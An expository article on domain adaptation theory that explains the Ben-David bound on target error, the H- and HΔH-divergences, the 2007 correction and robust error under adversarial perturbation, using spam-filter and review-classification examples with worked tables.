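# The Ben-David domain adaptation bound and the ideal classifier as a reference point, from ordinary to adversarial target error

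## Training on one distribution and predicting on another

Domain adaptation is the part of machine learning that deals with classifiers trained on one kind of data and used on another. A classifier is any rule that gives an input a label, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. The labelled examples come from a *source domain*, and the inputs people want labelled come from a *target domain*, where labels are few or missing. Much of the theory builds on an inequality that the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and several co-authors developed between 2006 and 2010. It shows that a classifier's error rate on the target is at most the sum of three terms: its error rate on the source, a distance between the two domains' inputs, and the combined error on both domains of an ideal classifier, which is unknown in practice. Researchers have since adapted the inequality to neural networks and, more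 recently, to inputs that an attacker has tampered with.

The standard example is a spam filter. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, describe a filter trained on the mail of a group of current users and then adapted for a new one. People mostly agree on what spam is, so the old labels should help, but each person receives a different mix of mail. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, describe someone who copies the settings of an office mailbox to a personal computer. The filter will probably flag many private messages as spam, because their content, attachments and senders are very different from those of office mail.

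How much error increases on a new distribution varies a lot. *CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) used older public mail to set phishing detectors to flag 1% of legitimate messages. On a collection from 2025, the same detectors flagged between 20.2% and 22.9% of legitimate messages. For a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day, that would mean roughly 2,000 false alarms instead of 100. Yet detectors of this type are close to perfect on held-out mail from the older collections. Their scores also still separated phishing from legitimate mail well on the new collection, but the cut-off chosen on older mail was wrong for the new mail.

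*AURA* (Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun, 2026) reports a much smaller drop in performance. Its detector's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged mail that is spam with the share of spam caught, was 0.986 on test mail from the eight collections that supplied its training data, and 0.950 and 0.944 on two unseen collections. The difference between the two studies may come partly from the tests. Hakim and colleagues traced their false alarms to changes in legitimate mail. In *AURA*, the legitimate half of both unseen collections came from the Enron corpus, an archive of one company's mail, so only the spam reflected the decade of change that the test covered. Someone who saw only the source results could not have told which of the two outcomes to expect.

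Product reviews raise the same problem. Dredze and Pereira (2007) pointed out in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* that people express approval differently for different products. Labeling reviews for every product type would cost too much, but a classifier trained only on book reviews won't have learned that "no longer stays closed" is a complaint about a deep fryer's lid. Even a change of reviewers matters somewhat. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for such shifts, a language model trained on about a million Yelp reviews predicted the right rating for 71.5% of reviews by new people, but for only 56.0% at the tenth-percentile reviewer. With just 25 reviews from each new reviewer, chance alone would have lowered the tenth-percentile figure to 60.1%, so differences between reviewers account for only the remaining four points.

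In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) ranked target domains by classifier accuracy without using labels, an easier task than estimating the accuracy itself. They used 15 Amazon product categories and tweets from 15 American cities. Large language models that predicted the classifier's mistakes did better than measures of how far the text had drifted, which were often unstable. The rankings were more reliable when the true accuracies were further apart.

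The learner usually has labelled inputs from the source and unlabelled inputs from the target, and the goal is a low error rate on the target. Researchers call this setting *unsupervised domain adaptation*.

### Error and disagreement

Ben-David and colleagues define a *domain* as a distribution D over inputs paired with a *labelling function* f that gives the correct label of each input. The source domain is ⟨D_S, f_S⟩ and the target domain is ⟨D_T, f_T⟩. With two labels, 0 and 1, f(x) may be a fraction when people disagree about the label of x. If 70% of users would mark a newsletter x as spam (label 1), then f(x) = 0.7.

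A *hypothesis* h is a classifier, a function from inputs to {0, 1}. The *hypothesis class* H is the set of classifiers among which the learner may choose, for instance all those that add up a weight for each word in an email and compare the total with a threshold. For any two functions h and g, their *disagreement* under the source distribution is

ε_S(h, g) = E_{x∼D_S} |h(x) − g(x)|,

where E stands for the average over inputs x from D_S. When both functions are classifiers, this is simply the probability that they give different labels. The *source error* is the disagreement between a classifier and the source labelling function, and the *target error* is its counterpart under D_T:

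ε_S(h) = ε_S(h, f_S)  and  ε_T(h) = ε_T(h, f_T).

For the newsletter above, a classifier that answers "spam" contributes |1 − 0.7| = 0.3, the chance that a randomly chosen user would object. Most of the later proofs depend on treating error as a kind of disagreement. Anyone with unlabelled target emails can count how often two filters disagree on them, but counting how often one filter is wrong requires labels.

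Learning theory already provides a good way to judge how far to trust a training result within a single domain. The *VC dimension* of H, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how rich the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Straight-line classifiers in the plane can do this for three suitably placed points but never for four, so their VC dimension is 3.

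One standard bound, which Redko and colleagues quote, says that with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier in a class of VC dimension d has a true error no larger than its error on m training examples plus

√( (4/m) · ( d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ) ) ).

For the straight-line classifiers, with δ = 0.05, this margin is about 0.116 at 10,000 examples and 0.014 at a million. So with enough examples, we can estimate the source error to any precision.

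An ordinary generalization bound does not apply to the target error, because it assumes that the training examples come from the distribution on which the classifier will be used. Two classifiers can agree on every input the source produces and disagree on all others, and no amount of source data can distinguish them. If the target produces only those other inputs and one classifier labels them all correctly, the other labels them all wrongly. Their target errors are then 0 and 1, although their source errors are equal.

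### The triangle inequality

The way forward is to compare a classifier with some third function. For any f1, f2 and f3, under any one distribution,

ε(f1, f2) ≤ ε(f1, f3) + ε(f2, f3).

A single email is enough to see why. Suppose f1 labels it spam and f2 does not, so that the left side counts 1. Whatever f3 answers, it differs from one of the two, and the right side counts at least 1 as well. If f1 and f2 agree, the left side counts 0 and there is nothing to check. Averaging over all emails gives the inequality. (For fractional values the same argument uses |a − b| ≤ |a − c| + |b − c|.)

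Now let f1 be the classifier h, let f2 be the target labelling function, and call the third function g:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h, g) + ε_T(g).

Suppose h and g disagree on 10 of 100 target emails and g mislabels 5. Then h mislabels at most 15. Exchanging g and the labelling function in the same inequality shows that h also mislabels at least 5, because the 10 disagreements cannot outnumber the combined mistakes of h and g. The first term on the right of the inequality, the disagreement between h and g, can be measured without labels. The only remaining difficulty is the second term, the target error of g.

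Nearly every bound in this literature comes from choosing g well. The inequality reduces to the tautology ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h) if g = h, because the disagreement is then zero, or if g is the true labelling function f_T, because the error of g is then zero. A useful *reference classifier* must have a small target error and a disagreement with h that can be measured or at least bounded. Ben-David and colleagues chose the classifier in H whose source and target errors have the smallest sum. Others have used a trained model, which makes the disagreement easy to compute but leaves the model's own target error unknown.

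### Changed inputs and changed labels

Two domains can differ in their inputs, in their labelling functions, or in both. When D_S and D_T differ but f_S = f_T, the change is a *covariate shift*. In the spam example, the new user receives different mail but would sort any given message as the old users did. The labelling functions would also differ if the new user wanted newsletters that everyone else marks as junk.

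Unlabelled target data can reveal a change in the inputs, since the two collections of emails will look different, but not a change in the labelling rule. In the extreme case, the inputs have the same distribution in both domains but every target label is reversed, so f_T = 1 − f_S. Comparing the inputs then shows no difference, but ε_T(h) = 1 − ε_S(h), so a classifier's target error rises as its source error falls.

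Any bound for unsupervised adaptation has to assume something about how source and target labels are related. Work on covariate shift assumes that the labelling rule is the same in both domains. Ben-David and colleagues make a weaker assumption, allowing the rules to differ as long as some single classifier does well under both. This seems plausible for product reviews, since a classifier that gives positive words positive weight and negative words negative weight should do reasonably well on both books and kitchenware.

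Covariate shift can also cause errors on the target. The example of two classifiers that agree on all source inputs and nowhere else is a case of covariate shift, because the labelling rule is the same for both distributions. The source labels are therefore correct for the target too, but the learner has no labels for inputs that never appear in the source.

### Inputs that an adversary has altered

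So far the target inputs have come from a distribution that nobody controls. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, in order to make a classifier err. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, describe the attacker by a *perturbation set*, written here as B(x), which contains every version of x that the attacker may present. For images a common choice is to let each pixel value move by at most a fixed amount ε, which has nothing to do with the error ε(h). The *robust error* of h is the probability that at least one version in B(x) fools it:

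ε^rob(h) = E_{(x,y)} [ max over z in B(x) of 1[h(z) ≠ y] ],

where y is the correct label of the original x, and 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With x from the target domain this is the *robust target error*.

If B(x) contains x, robust error is at least as large as ordinary error. When h mislabels x, the ordinary error on x is 1, and the maximum is also 1 because the attacker can leave x unchanged. When h labels x correctly, the ordinary error is 0 and the maximum is 0 or 1. Robust and ordinary error are equal when B(x) = {x}, because the attacker can't change anything. If B(x) did not contain x, the attacker would have to alter every input and might turn some mistakes into correct answers, so robust error could be lower than ordinary error.

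In practice, the gap between ordinary and adversarial error is wide. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed 186 models built to resist adversarial attacks. The most robust one on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, mislabels 6.4% of the unaltered test images and 24.72% under attack, when each pixel value may change by up to 8/255 of its range. The attacks therefore cause errors on about 18% of the images. The measured robust error is a lower bound, because it comes from a fixed set of four attack methods and a better attack could find more errors.

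Models of this kind come from *adversarial training*, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presented as two nested problems. The inner problem is a maximisation, which searches B(x) for the version of each training input on which the current model does worst. The outer problem is a minimisation, which adjusts the model to do better on those versions. Adversarially trained models are less accurate on ordinary inputs. Bunzel found that they scored an average of 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 than ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar design, and 17.5 points lower on the hundred-class CIFAR-100 (14.0 when only exact design matches are counted).

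Low robust error is also harder to learn from a sample, even when the training and test data come from the same distribution. For ordinary error, a finite VC dimension is enough for a learner that picks the classifier in H with the fewest training mistakes to come close to the best in H, given enough data. Montasser and colleagues constructed a class of VC dimension at most 1, and a perturbation set, for which no learner confined to H can do the same for robust error, even when some classifier in H has a robust error of zero. They also proved that learners allowed to output a classifier outside H can do so for any H of finite VC dimension, though they sometimes need far more data.

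A second domain adds a further obstacle, because the inner search requires the correct label y to identify mistakes, and target inputs have no labels. *TAROT* (Yang, Lee and Kim, 2025) describes a common strategy of using *pseudo-labels*, which are a model's predictions treated as if they were true. Training then reduces disagreement with the model that supplied the labels, but it does not reveal that model's mistakes on the target.

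A learner in this position can measure the source error of h, compare the two sets of inputs, and count disagreements between any classifiers it has, but it cannot measure the target error, ordinary or robust. Which of the measurable quantities bound the target error, and under what assumptions about the labels?

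## The first bounds and a measurable distance between domains, 2004 to 2007

Comparing the inputs of two domains requires no labels, so the earliest bounds start there. If both domains follow the same labelling rule, a classifier's error can differ between them only because some inputs are more common in one than in the other. Ben-David and colleagues begin their 2010 paper with a bound that follows from this idea. For any classifier h,

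ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁(D_S, D_T) + min{ E_{x∼D_S} |f_S(x) − f_T(x)|, E_{x∼D_T} |f_S(x) − f_T(x)| }.

The last term is the average difference between the two labelling functions, which is zero under covariate shift. The middle term is the *L1 divergence*, also known as total variation (some authors use that name for half of it):

d₁(D_S, D_T) = 2 sup_B | Pr_{D_S}[B] − Pr_{D_T}[B] |.

Here B ranges over all sets of inputs that have a probability under both distributions, and sup, the supremum, is in effect the largest value. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they never produce the same input.

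The proof goes through ε_S(h, f_T), the error that h would have on the old users' mail if the new user had sorted it. This quantity differs from the source error only in the labels, so by the triangle inequality the two are at most E_{x∼D_S} |f_S(x) − f_T(x)| apart. It differs from the target error only in the distribution of the inputs. If φ_S and φ_T are the densities of the two distributions, that second gap is at most

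∫ |φ_S(x) − φ_T(x)| · |h(x) − f_T(x)| dx ≤ ∫ |φ_S(x) − φ_T(x)| dx = d₁(D_S, D_T),

because |h(x) − f_T(x)| never exceeds 1. Adding both gaps to the source error gives the bound. The same argument with ε_T(h, f_S) in the middle averages the label difference over target inputs instead, and the bound uses whichever average is smaller.

Suppose an office mailbox receives 60% work mail, 30% newsletters and 10% private mail, while a home mailbox receives 20%, 30% and 50%. Messages of each kind look alike in both places, and the labelling rule is the same. A filter that mislabels 5% of work mail, 5% of newsletters and 25% of private mail has a source error of 7% and a target error of 15%. Private mail goes from 10% to 50%, and no set of messages changes more, so d₁ = 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the bound is 0.07 + 0.8 = 0.87. Half of d₁ would be enough, since |h(x) − f_T(x)| lies between 0 and 1, but the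 bound would then be 0.47, still far above the actual target error of 0.15.

The third function in this argument's triangle inequality is the target's labelling function, not an ideal classifier. The labelling function could be anything, so the inputs on which h errs could form any set. The supremum therefore has to cover every set, which makes the bound hard to use.

### Why the L1 divergence is hard to measure

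The obvious estimate of d₁, which replaces each probability with a share of a sample, can be 2, the maximum, even if both collections of email came from the same mailbox. This happens whenever no message occurs in both collections, because the set B of all messages in the first contains 100% of the first collection and none of the second.

Better methods exist, but they still need too much data. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Batu, Fortnow and colleagues, 2010) gives a test that distinguishes nearly identical distributions over n possible outcomes from clearly different ones, using a number of samples that grows roughly as n^(2/3). It also reports a lower bound by Valiant with the same growth, which replaced an incomplete argument in the 2000 conference version. *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2013) established the best rate up to constant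 factors. If emails are described only by which of 100 words they contain, n is 2^100 and n^(2/3) is about 10^20. Estimating how large the divergence is takes more data than testing whether it is close to zero. *Minimax Estimation of the L₁ Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) showed that in the worst case the best estimator with m samples does about as well as the obvious one with m ln m, a saving of only a logarithmic factor. For inputs with infinitely many possible values, no fixed sample size is enough for all distributions.

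Simpler distances can be easy to test but very small even for distributions that share no outcomes. For example, the sample size needed to test the Euclidean distance between two lists of probabilities does not depend on n, but the distance is only 0.002 between two distributions that are uniform on opposite halves of a million outcomes.

The L1 divergence also includes differences that do not matter to the classifiers in use. Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004), in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, mention two distributions over real numbers that differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5. If one distribution is uniform between 0 and 1 and the other is uniform over the same interval with those numbers removed, their L1 divergence is 0.2, but a classifier that compares the number with a threshold would assign each label to almost exactly the same share of numbers under both.

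### Restricting the sets

Kifer and colleagues were not working on domain adaptation. They wanted to detect when the process behind a stream of data had changed, for instance the strength of metal beams leaving a factory, by comparing a fixed window of early readings with a sliding window of recent ones. Their solution was to choose a family A of sets in advance and take the supremum only over that family:

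d_A(P, P′) = 2 sup_{A∈A} | P(A) − P′(A) |.

They describe this *A-distance* as the largest change in probability of a set that the user cares about. For readings on a line, these sets might be all intervals. If they are instead all sets of the form "smaller than x", the A-distance is twice the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a classical measure of the difference between two samples.

For classifiers, the natural family is the collection of sets that members of H pick out. Write I(h) for the set of inputs that h labels 1. The *H-divergence* is then

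d_H(D, D′) = 2 sup_{h∈H} | Pr_D[I(h)] − Pr_{D′}[I(h)] |.

The H-divergence cannot exceed the L1 divergence, because it is a supremum over fewer sets. In the example with the ninth decimal digit, it is about one billionth for threshold classifiers.

A finite VC dimension makes this distance measurable. Kifer and colleagues took a sample of size m from each distribution and bounded the chance that, for any set in the family, the difference in sample shares is off by ε or more. That chance is less than

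4 · Π(2m) · e^(−mε²/4),

where Π(2m) is the largest number of different ways in which the family can divide 2m points. With VC dimension d, this number is at most about (2m)^d. So the first factor grows only as a power of m, while the exponential shrinks much faster. Because the H-divergence doubles the difference in probability, an error of ε in the distance corresponds to ε/2 in the formula. Setting the result equal to δ and solving gives the sampling lemma: with probability at least 1 − δ,

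d_H(D, D′) ≤ d̂_H(U, U′) + 4 √( (d ln(2m) + ln(4/δ)) / m ),

where d̂_H(U, U′) is the same distance computed on the two samples U and U′. (The 2010 paper has 2/δ in place of 4/δ, which barely changes the result.) For straight-line classifiers in the plane, with δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.23 at 10,000 inputs per domain and 0.028 at a million. The number of possible inputs no longer matters.

The distance now depends on H. If H contained every possible classifier, the H-divergence would equal the L1 divergence, and the estimation problem would return. Redko and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with source and target points mixed in the plane. A linear classifier can't separate them, but a more flexible one does so fairly well. The richer class therefore gives a larger measured distance, and its higher VC dimension also widens the sampling margin.

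Kifer and colleagues also considered distances that measure a change in a set's probability relative to that probability, since a drop from 0.1 to 0 may be more noteworthy than one from 0.5 to 0.4. Their experiments suggested that these relative distances detect some changes better. The additive distance is the right one for bounding error, because if a classifier errs on a set, raising the set's probability by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the classifier's error, however common the set was before.

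### Estimating the distance with a domain classifier

Finding the set with the largest difference is a classification problem. Given m source emails and m target emails, we ignore whether they are spam and label every source email 0 and every target email 1. We then train a classifier from H, called a *domain classifier*, to predict which domain each email came from.

Suppose it answers "target" on 30% of the source emails and 80% of the target emails. The set I(h) of inputs that it labels 1 then has a difference in probability of 0.5, which gives a distance of 1 after doubling. The same figures also describe its mistakes, since it is wrong on 30% of the source emails and 20% of the target emails, and 1 − (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.5. The classifier with the smallest sum of these two error rates therefore picks out the set with the largest difference:

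d̂_H(U, U′) = 2 ( 1 − min_{h∈H} [ share of source inputs labelled 1 + share of target inputs labelled 0 ] ).

This is Lemma 2 of the 2010 paper. The bracket in the printed lemma counts source inputs labelled 0 and target inputs labelled 1, which are correct answers under the labelling above. The minimum is the same because the lemma assumes a *symmetric* class, which contains the reverse 1 − h of every classifier h.

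Each share in the bracket is out of m, so their sum is twice the ordinary error rate e, which is the number of mistakes divided by the 2m inputs. The distance is therefore 2(1 − 2e). Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues gave it in this form in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* in 2006.

| Ordinary error e of the best domain classifier | Sum in the bracket, 2e | Distance, 2(1 − 2e) |
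|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0% | 0 | 2 |

An error of 50% is no better than guessing, so the domains are indistinguishable to H. Using e instead of 2e in the bracket would give a distance of 1 for identical domains. Unequal sample sizes can also make the distance too large. With 9,000 source emails and 1,000 target emails, a classifier that always answers "source" is wrong only 10% of the time, and the formula would give 1.6. Averaging the error rates of the two domains (0% and 100%) gives e = 50% and the correct distance of 0.

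Researchers usually train the domain classifier on one part of the data and count its errors on the rest. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) does this and calls the resulting number the *proxy A-distance*. If the errors were counted on the training data, a flexible classifier could reach a low error by memorising individual emails, and the distance would be too high.

The more serious problem is that training may not find the best classifier in H. For linear classifiers, even approximating the smallest possible number of mistakes is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in general unless P = NP. Kifer and colleagues could compute their distance exactly for intervals on a line, but left the problem open in higher dimensions. In their 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on a smoother substitute for the error count that is efficient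 to minimise.

An imperfect domain classifier makes more mistakes than the best one in H, so it gives a smaller distance. If the best classifier errs on 10% of inputs, the sample distance is 1.6, while a trained classifier that errs on 30% gives only 0.8. Because the distance is part of an upper bound on the target error, underestimating it can bring the calculated bound below the true error. The sampling lemma does not correct this, since it covers the gap between samples and distributions but not the gap between the trained classifier and the best one. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged in 2006 that their estimate did not give a valid upper bound, and used it to compare representations.

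### Learned representations and the 2006 bound

A representation is a function R that turns an input into a list of numbers for the classifier to use. The goal of the 2006 paper was to explain why some representations make adaptation easier. Its main example was *structural correspondence learning*, which Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira had recently proposed. This method starts with "pivot" features that are frequent in both domains, and describes other features by how often they occur with the pivots. Two words that often occur with the same pivots therefore get similar representations, even if each word is common in only one domain.

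The explanation took the form of a bound. Ben-David and colleagues assumed one labelling rule f for both domains and measured everything after applying R. Writing D̃_S and D̃_T for the distributions of the represented inputs, and leaving out the sampling terms, their bound was

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d_H(D̃_S, D̃_T) + λ.

The new term λ is the joint error of the *ideal joint hypothesis* h*, the reference classifier in H with the smallest sum of source and target error. The inputs on which h and f disagree can form any set, but h and h* both belong to H, so the distance between the domains only has to cover sets on which two members of H disagree. The bound then adds λ to account for the errors of h*.

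Nobody can check that the ideal classifier's combined error on the source and target is small without target labels, since the labelling rule may match some classifier in H perfectly on the source but match none of them on the target. Ben-David and his colleagues acknowledged this, but believed that such cases do not arise in realistic problems when H is rich enough, because the labelling rule is usually about equally simple in both domains.

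Under that assumption, a good representation should give both a low source error and a small distance. The experiments tested this on part-of-speech tagging, which means marking each word as a noun, verb and so on. The source was *Wall Street Journal* text, with 100 labelled sentences, and the target was biomedical abstracts. The researchers measured the distance using 500,000 unlabelled words from each domain. They compared the original three million features with two 200-dimensional representations, one from structural correspondence learning and one from a random projection, which mixes the original features with random weights. The fourth column of the table gives the domain-classifier error e that corresponds to each distance, where the distance equals 2(1 − 2e).

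| Representation | Training loss on the source | Estimated distance | Corresponding domain-classifier error | Tagging error on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 5.1% | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 44.4% | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 44.7% | 21.6% |

Neither training loss nor distance predicts the tagging error on its own. The original features had the lowest training loss, and the random projection had a much smaller distance between domains than they did, but its error was more than twice as high as theirs. (The paper's text describes its error as much lower, which must be a slip, since it contradicts the table.) Structural correspondence learning did well on both measures and had the lowest error.

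The comparison supports the general idea, but it covers only three representations, and λ can also differ among them. A random projection may blur the features that distinguish nouns from verbs, in which case no classifier would do well in either domain.

The samples are also too small for the bound to give a useful guarantee. Linear classifiers in 200 dimensions have a VC dimension of 201. Even if every word counts as an independent draw, the sampling margin for the distance is about 0.30, which is larger than the measured distance of 0.211. With roughly 2,500 labelled words in the source sentences, the margin on the source error is about 1.17, so the full bound would exceed 1.

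Ben-David and colleagues suggested learning a representation by minimising the source error and the distance between domains together, instead of choosing one by hand. Neural networks trained against a domain classifier later did this, and *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) cites Lemma 2 as a motivation for maximising that classifier's errors.

### The correction of 2007

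The 2006 proof mistakenly used d_H to bound how much the disagreement between h and h* can change from source to target. d_H covers the sets that single classifiers pick out, and the set on which two classifiers disagree may not be one of these.

A small example shows that the bound can fail. Let H contain two spam filters, one that flags every message with the word "free" and one that flags every message with the word "offer", together with their reverses. In the source, half the messages contain both words and the other half contain neither. In the target, half contain only "free" and half contain only "offer". Each filter flags exactly half of the messages in both domains, so d_H = 0. Suppose that in both domains a message is spam exactly when it contains "free". The "free" filter is then always right, so λ = 0. The "offer" filter is always right on the source and always wrong on the target.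 Its source error, d_H and λ are all 0, so the 2006 bound on its target error is 0, but its actual target error is 1.

Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues corrected the mistake in 2007 in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*. They replaced d_H with half of the HΔH-divergence, which takes the supremum over the sets on which two classifiers in H disagree. In the example, the two filters never disagree on the source and always disagree on the target, so the HΔH-divergence is 2. The corrected bound is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, which equals the target error of the "offer" filter.

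The corrected bound requires the HΔH-divergence, which is defined over more complicated sets than d_H, but an ordinary domain classifier from H estimates only d_H. For linear classifiers, the HΔH-divergence is at least as large as d_H. The estimate can therefore be too low, both because training may miss the best domain classifier and because even the best one measures only d_H.

Blitzer and colleagues also gave each domain its own labelling function, where the 2006 paper had assumed a common one, and analysed training on a mixture of source and target labels. Another result covers several sources at once, each with a weight α_j. One of their examples is predicting gender from height. If the training data contain more girls than boys but the target has a different balance, a classifier trained on the unweighted data puts the dividing height in the wrong place. Giving the boys more weight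 can make the training mixture match the target.

For this setting, they bounded the error of the classifier ĥ that does best on the weighted training data. Apart from sampling terms,

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_T(h_T*) + 2γ_α + d_{HΔH}(D_α, D_T),

where D_α is the weighted mixture of the sources. Two ideal classifiers have a part in this result. The ideal target classifier h_T* sets the standard against which the bound compares ĥ. The quantity γ_α is a joint error, the smallest sum of target error and weighted source error that any single classifier in H can reach. A good choice of weights can reduce the distance, but the bound is still weak if no classifier does well on both the mixture and the target.

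The experiments used Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target and reviews of other products as sources. Because the HΔH-divergence was too hard to compute, Blitzer and colleagues trained a linear domain classifier and subtracted its average training loss from 1. The result is 0 for indistinguishable domains and 1 for domains that the classifier separates perfectly and by a sufficient margin. By this measure, kitchen appliances were closest to clothing, at 0.336, followed by electronics at 0.447, DVDs at 0.715 and books at 0.780. More distant sources led to higher error on clothing reviews. The bound's numerical value was of little use, however, because for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. Including λ, which the researchers left out because they expected it to be small, would have raised the bound further.

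## The 2010 theorem, its proof and its first test

Ben-David and colleagues restated the corrected bound in 2010 as Theorem 2 of their journal paper, which became the standard reference. In symbols, the ideal joint hypothesis and its joint error are

h* = argmin_{h∈H} [ ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ],  λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*).

The proof only needs h* to exist, so nobody has to find it.

The distance between the domains also needs an exact definition. The *symmetric difference class* HΔH contains one function for every pair of classifiers h and h′ in H. This function is 1 on the inputs where h and h′ give different labels and 0 elsewhere. The HΔH-divergence is the H-divergence computed for this larger class, so it compares how often two classifiers disagree in each domain:

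d_{HΔH}(D_S, D_T) = 2 sup_{h,h′∈H} | ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′) |.

No labels appear in it. It follows directly that for any particular pair h and h′ in H,

| ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′) | ≤ ½ d_{HΔH}(D_S, D_T),

because the largest gap over all pairs is at least as large as the gap for one of them. The ½ only cancels the 2 in the definition.

### The theorem and its proof

Let H have VC dimension d, and take m′ unlabelled inputs from each domain. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

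ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂_{HΔH} + 4 √( (2d ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′ ) + λ,

where d̂_{HΔH} is the divergence computed on the two samples. Because the inequality holds for all of H at once, it also covers a classifier that someone picks after looking at the data.

The proof starts on the target and uses h* as the reference classifier in the triangle inequality:

Line 1: ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*).

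The first half of λ, the target error of h*, enters here. What remains is the disagreement between h and h* on the target. The next line replaces it with their disagreement on the source and adds the difference:

Line 2: ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h, h*) + | ε_T(h, h*) − ε_S(h, h*) |.

Both h and h* belong to H, so half the divergence covers the difference:

Line 3: ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d_{HΔH}(D_S, D_T).

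A second triangle inequality, this time on the source, splits the disagreement into two source errors:

Line 4: ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) + ½ d_{HΔH}(D_S, D_T).

This line introduces the source error of h and the source error of h*, which is the second term of λ. The two errors of h* sum to λ, so the bound becomes ε_S(h) + ½ d_{HΔH} + λ. The proof then uses the sampling lemma to replace the true divergence with its estimate plus a margin.

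The four lines still hold if any other classifier g in H replaces the ideal classifier h*, and the bound then ends with ε_S(g) + ε_T(g). Choosing h* makes this last term as small as possible. The reference classifier must belong to H, because line 3 fails otherwise.

The argument is easy to reuse. *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) applies the same steps to models that predict intermediate concepts before the label. Its bound uses the same ideal classifier and divergence, and adds a term for how far the predicted concepts are from the correct ones.

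### A worked example with five inputs

Suppose a program gives every email a suspicion score from 1 to 5, and a spam filter uses only that score. The old users call a message spam if it scores 3 or more, while the new user does so only at 4 or more. The new user's mail also has higher scores on average.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
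| Target probability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Source label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Target label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Let H contain the threshold filters h_t, where h_t(x) = 1 if x ≥ t. The last filter, h_6, never flags anything. Two filters give different labels to the scores between their thresholds, so the HΔH-divergence is twice the largest gap between the source and target probabilities of any block of neighbouring scores. The block {4, 5} has the largest gap, with probability 0.2 in the source and 0.6 in the target, so half the divergence is 0.4.

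| Filter | Source error | Target error | Sum | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h_1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| h_2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| h_3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| h_4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| h_5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| h_6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

h_3 and h_4 tie for the smallest sum, so both are ideal joint hypotheses and λ = 0.2. A learner with plenty of source labels would choose h_3. The bound on h_3's target error is 0 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and its true target error is 0.2.

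The bound also ranks the filters by source error alone, since the other two terms are the same for all of them. It is therefore lower for h_3 than for h_4, even though h_4 makes no mistakes on the target.

Going through the proof with h = h_3 and h* = h_4 shows where the extra 0.4 comes from. The two filters disagree only on score 3, which has probability 0.2 in both domains.

| Line | Terms on the right | Total |
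|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.2 + 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 | 0.6 |

Both triangle inequalities hold with equality here. All the slack comes from line 3, which replaces the zero gap for one pair of filters with the largest gap for any pair. The result is the same with h* = h_3, because h and h* are then the same filter and so never disagree.

The divergence term takes a supremum because h* is unknown. Fixing h = h_3 and searching only over the second classifier would not help in this example, since h_3 and h_6 also have a gap of 0.4. An assumption about λ can also tighten the divergence term, because it can rule out poor candidates for h* such as h_6, which has a source error of 0.4. If the learner could assume that λ is at most 0.2, only h_3 and h_4 would remain as candidates. Neither has a gap with h_3, so the bound would fall to 0.2,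 which is the true error.

In other cases the full supremum is necessary. For the "free" and "offer" filters that exposed the mistake in the 2006 proof, the bound and the target error are both 1, so the bound would not hold for every problem if the constant in front of the divergence were smaller.

### The size of the sampling term

The example used exact probabilities. With samples, the bound also includes the square-root term, which is large for the classifiers that people actually use. A linear classifier on 1,600 word features has VC dimension 1,601. With δ = 0.05 and 5,000 unlabelled inputs per domain, the term is

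4 √( (3,202 × ln 10,000 + ln 40) / 5,000 ) ≈ 9.7.

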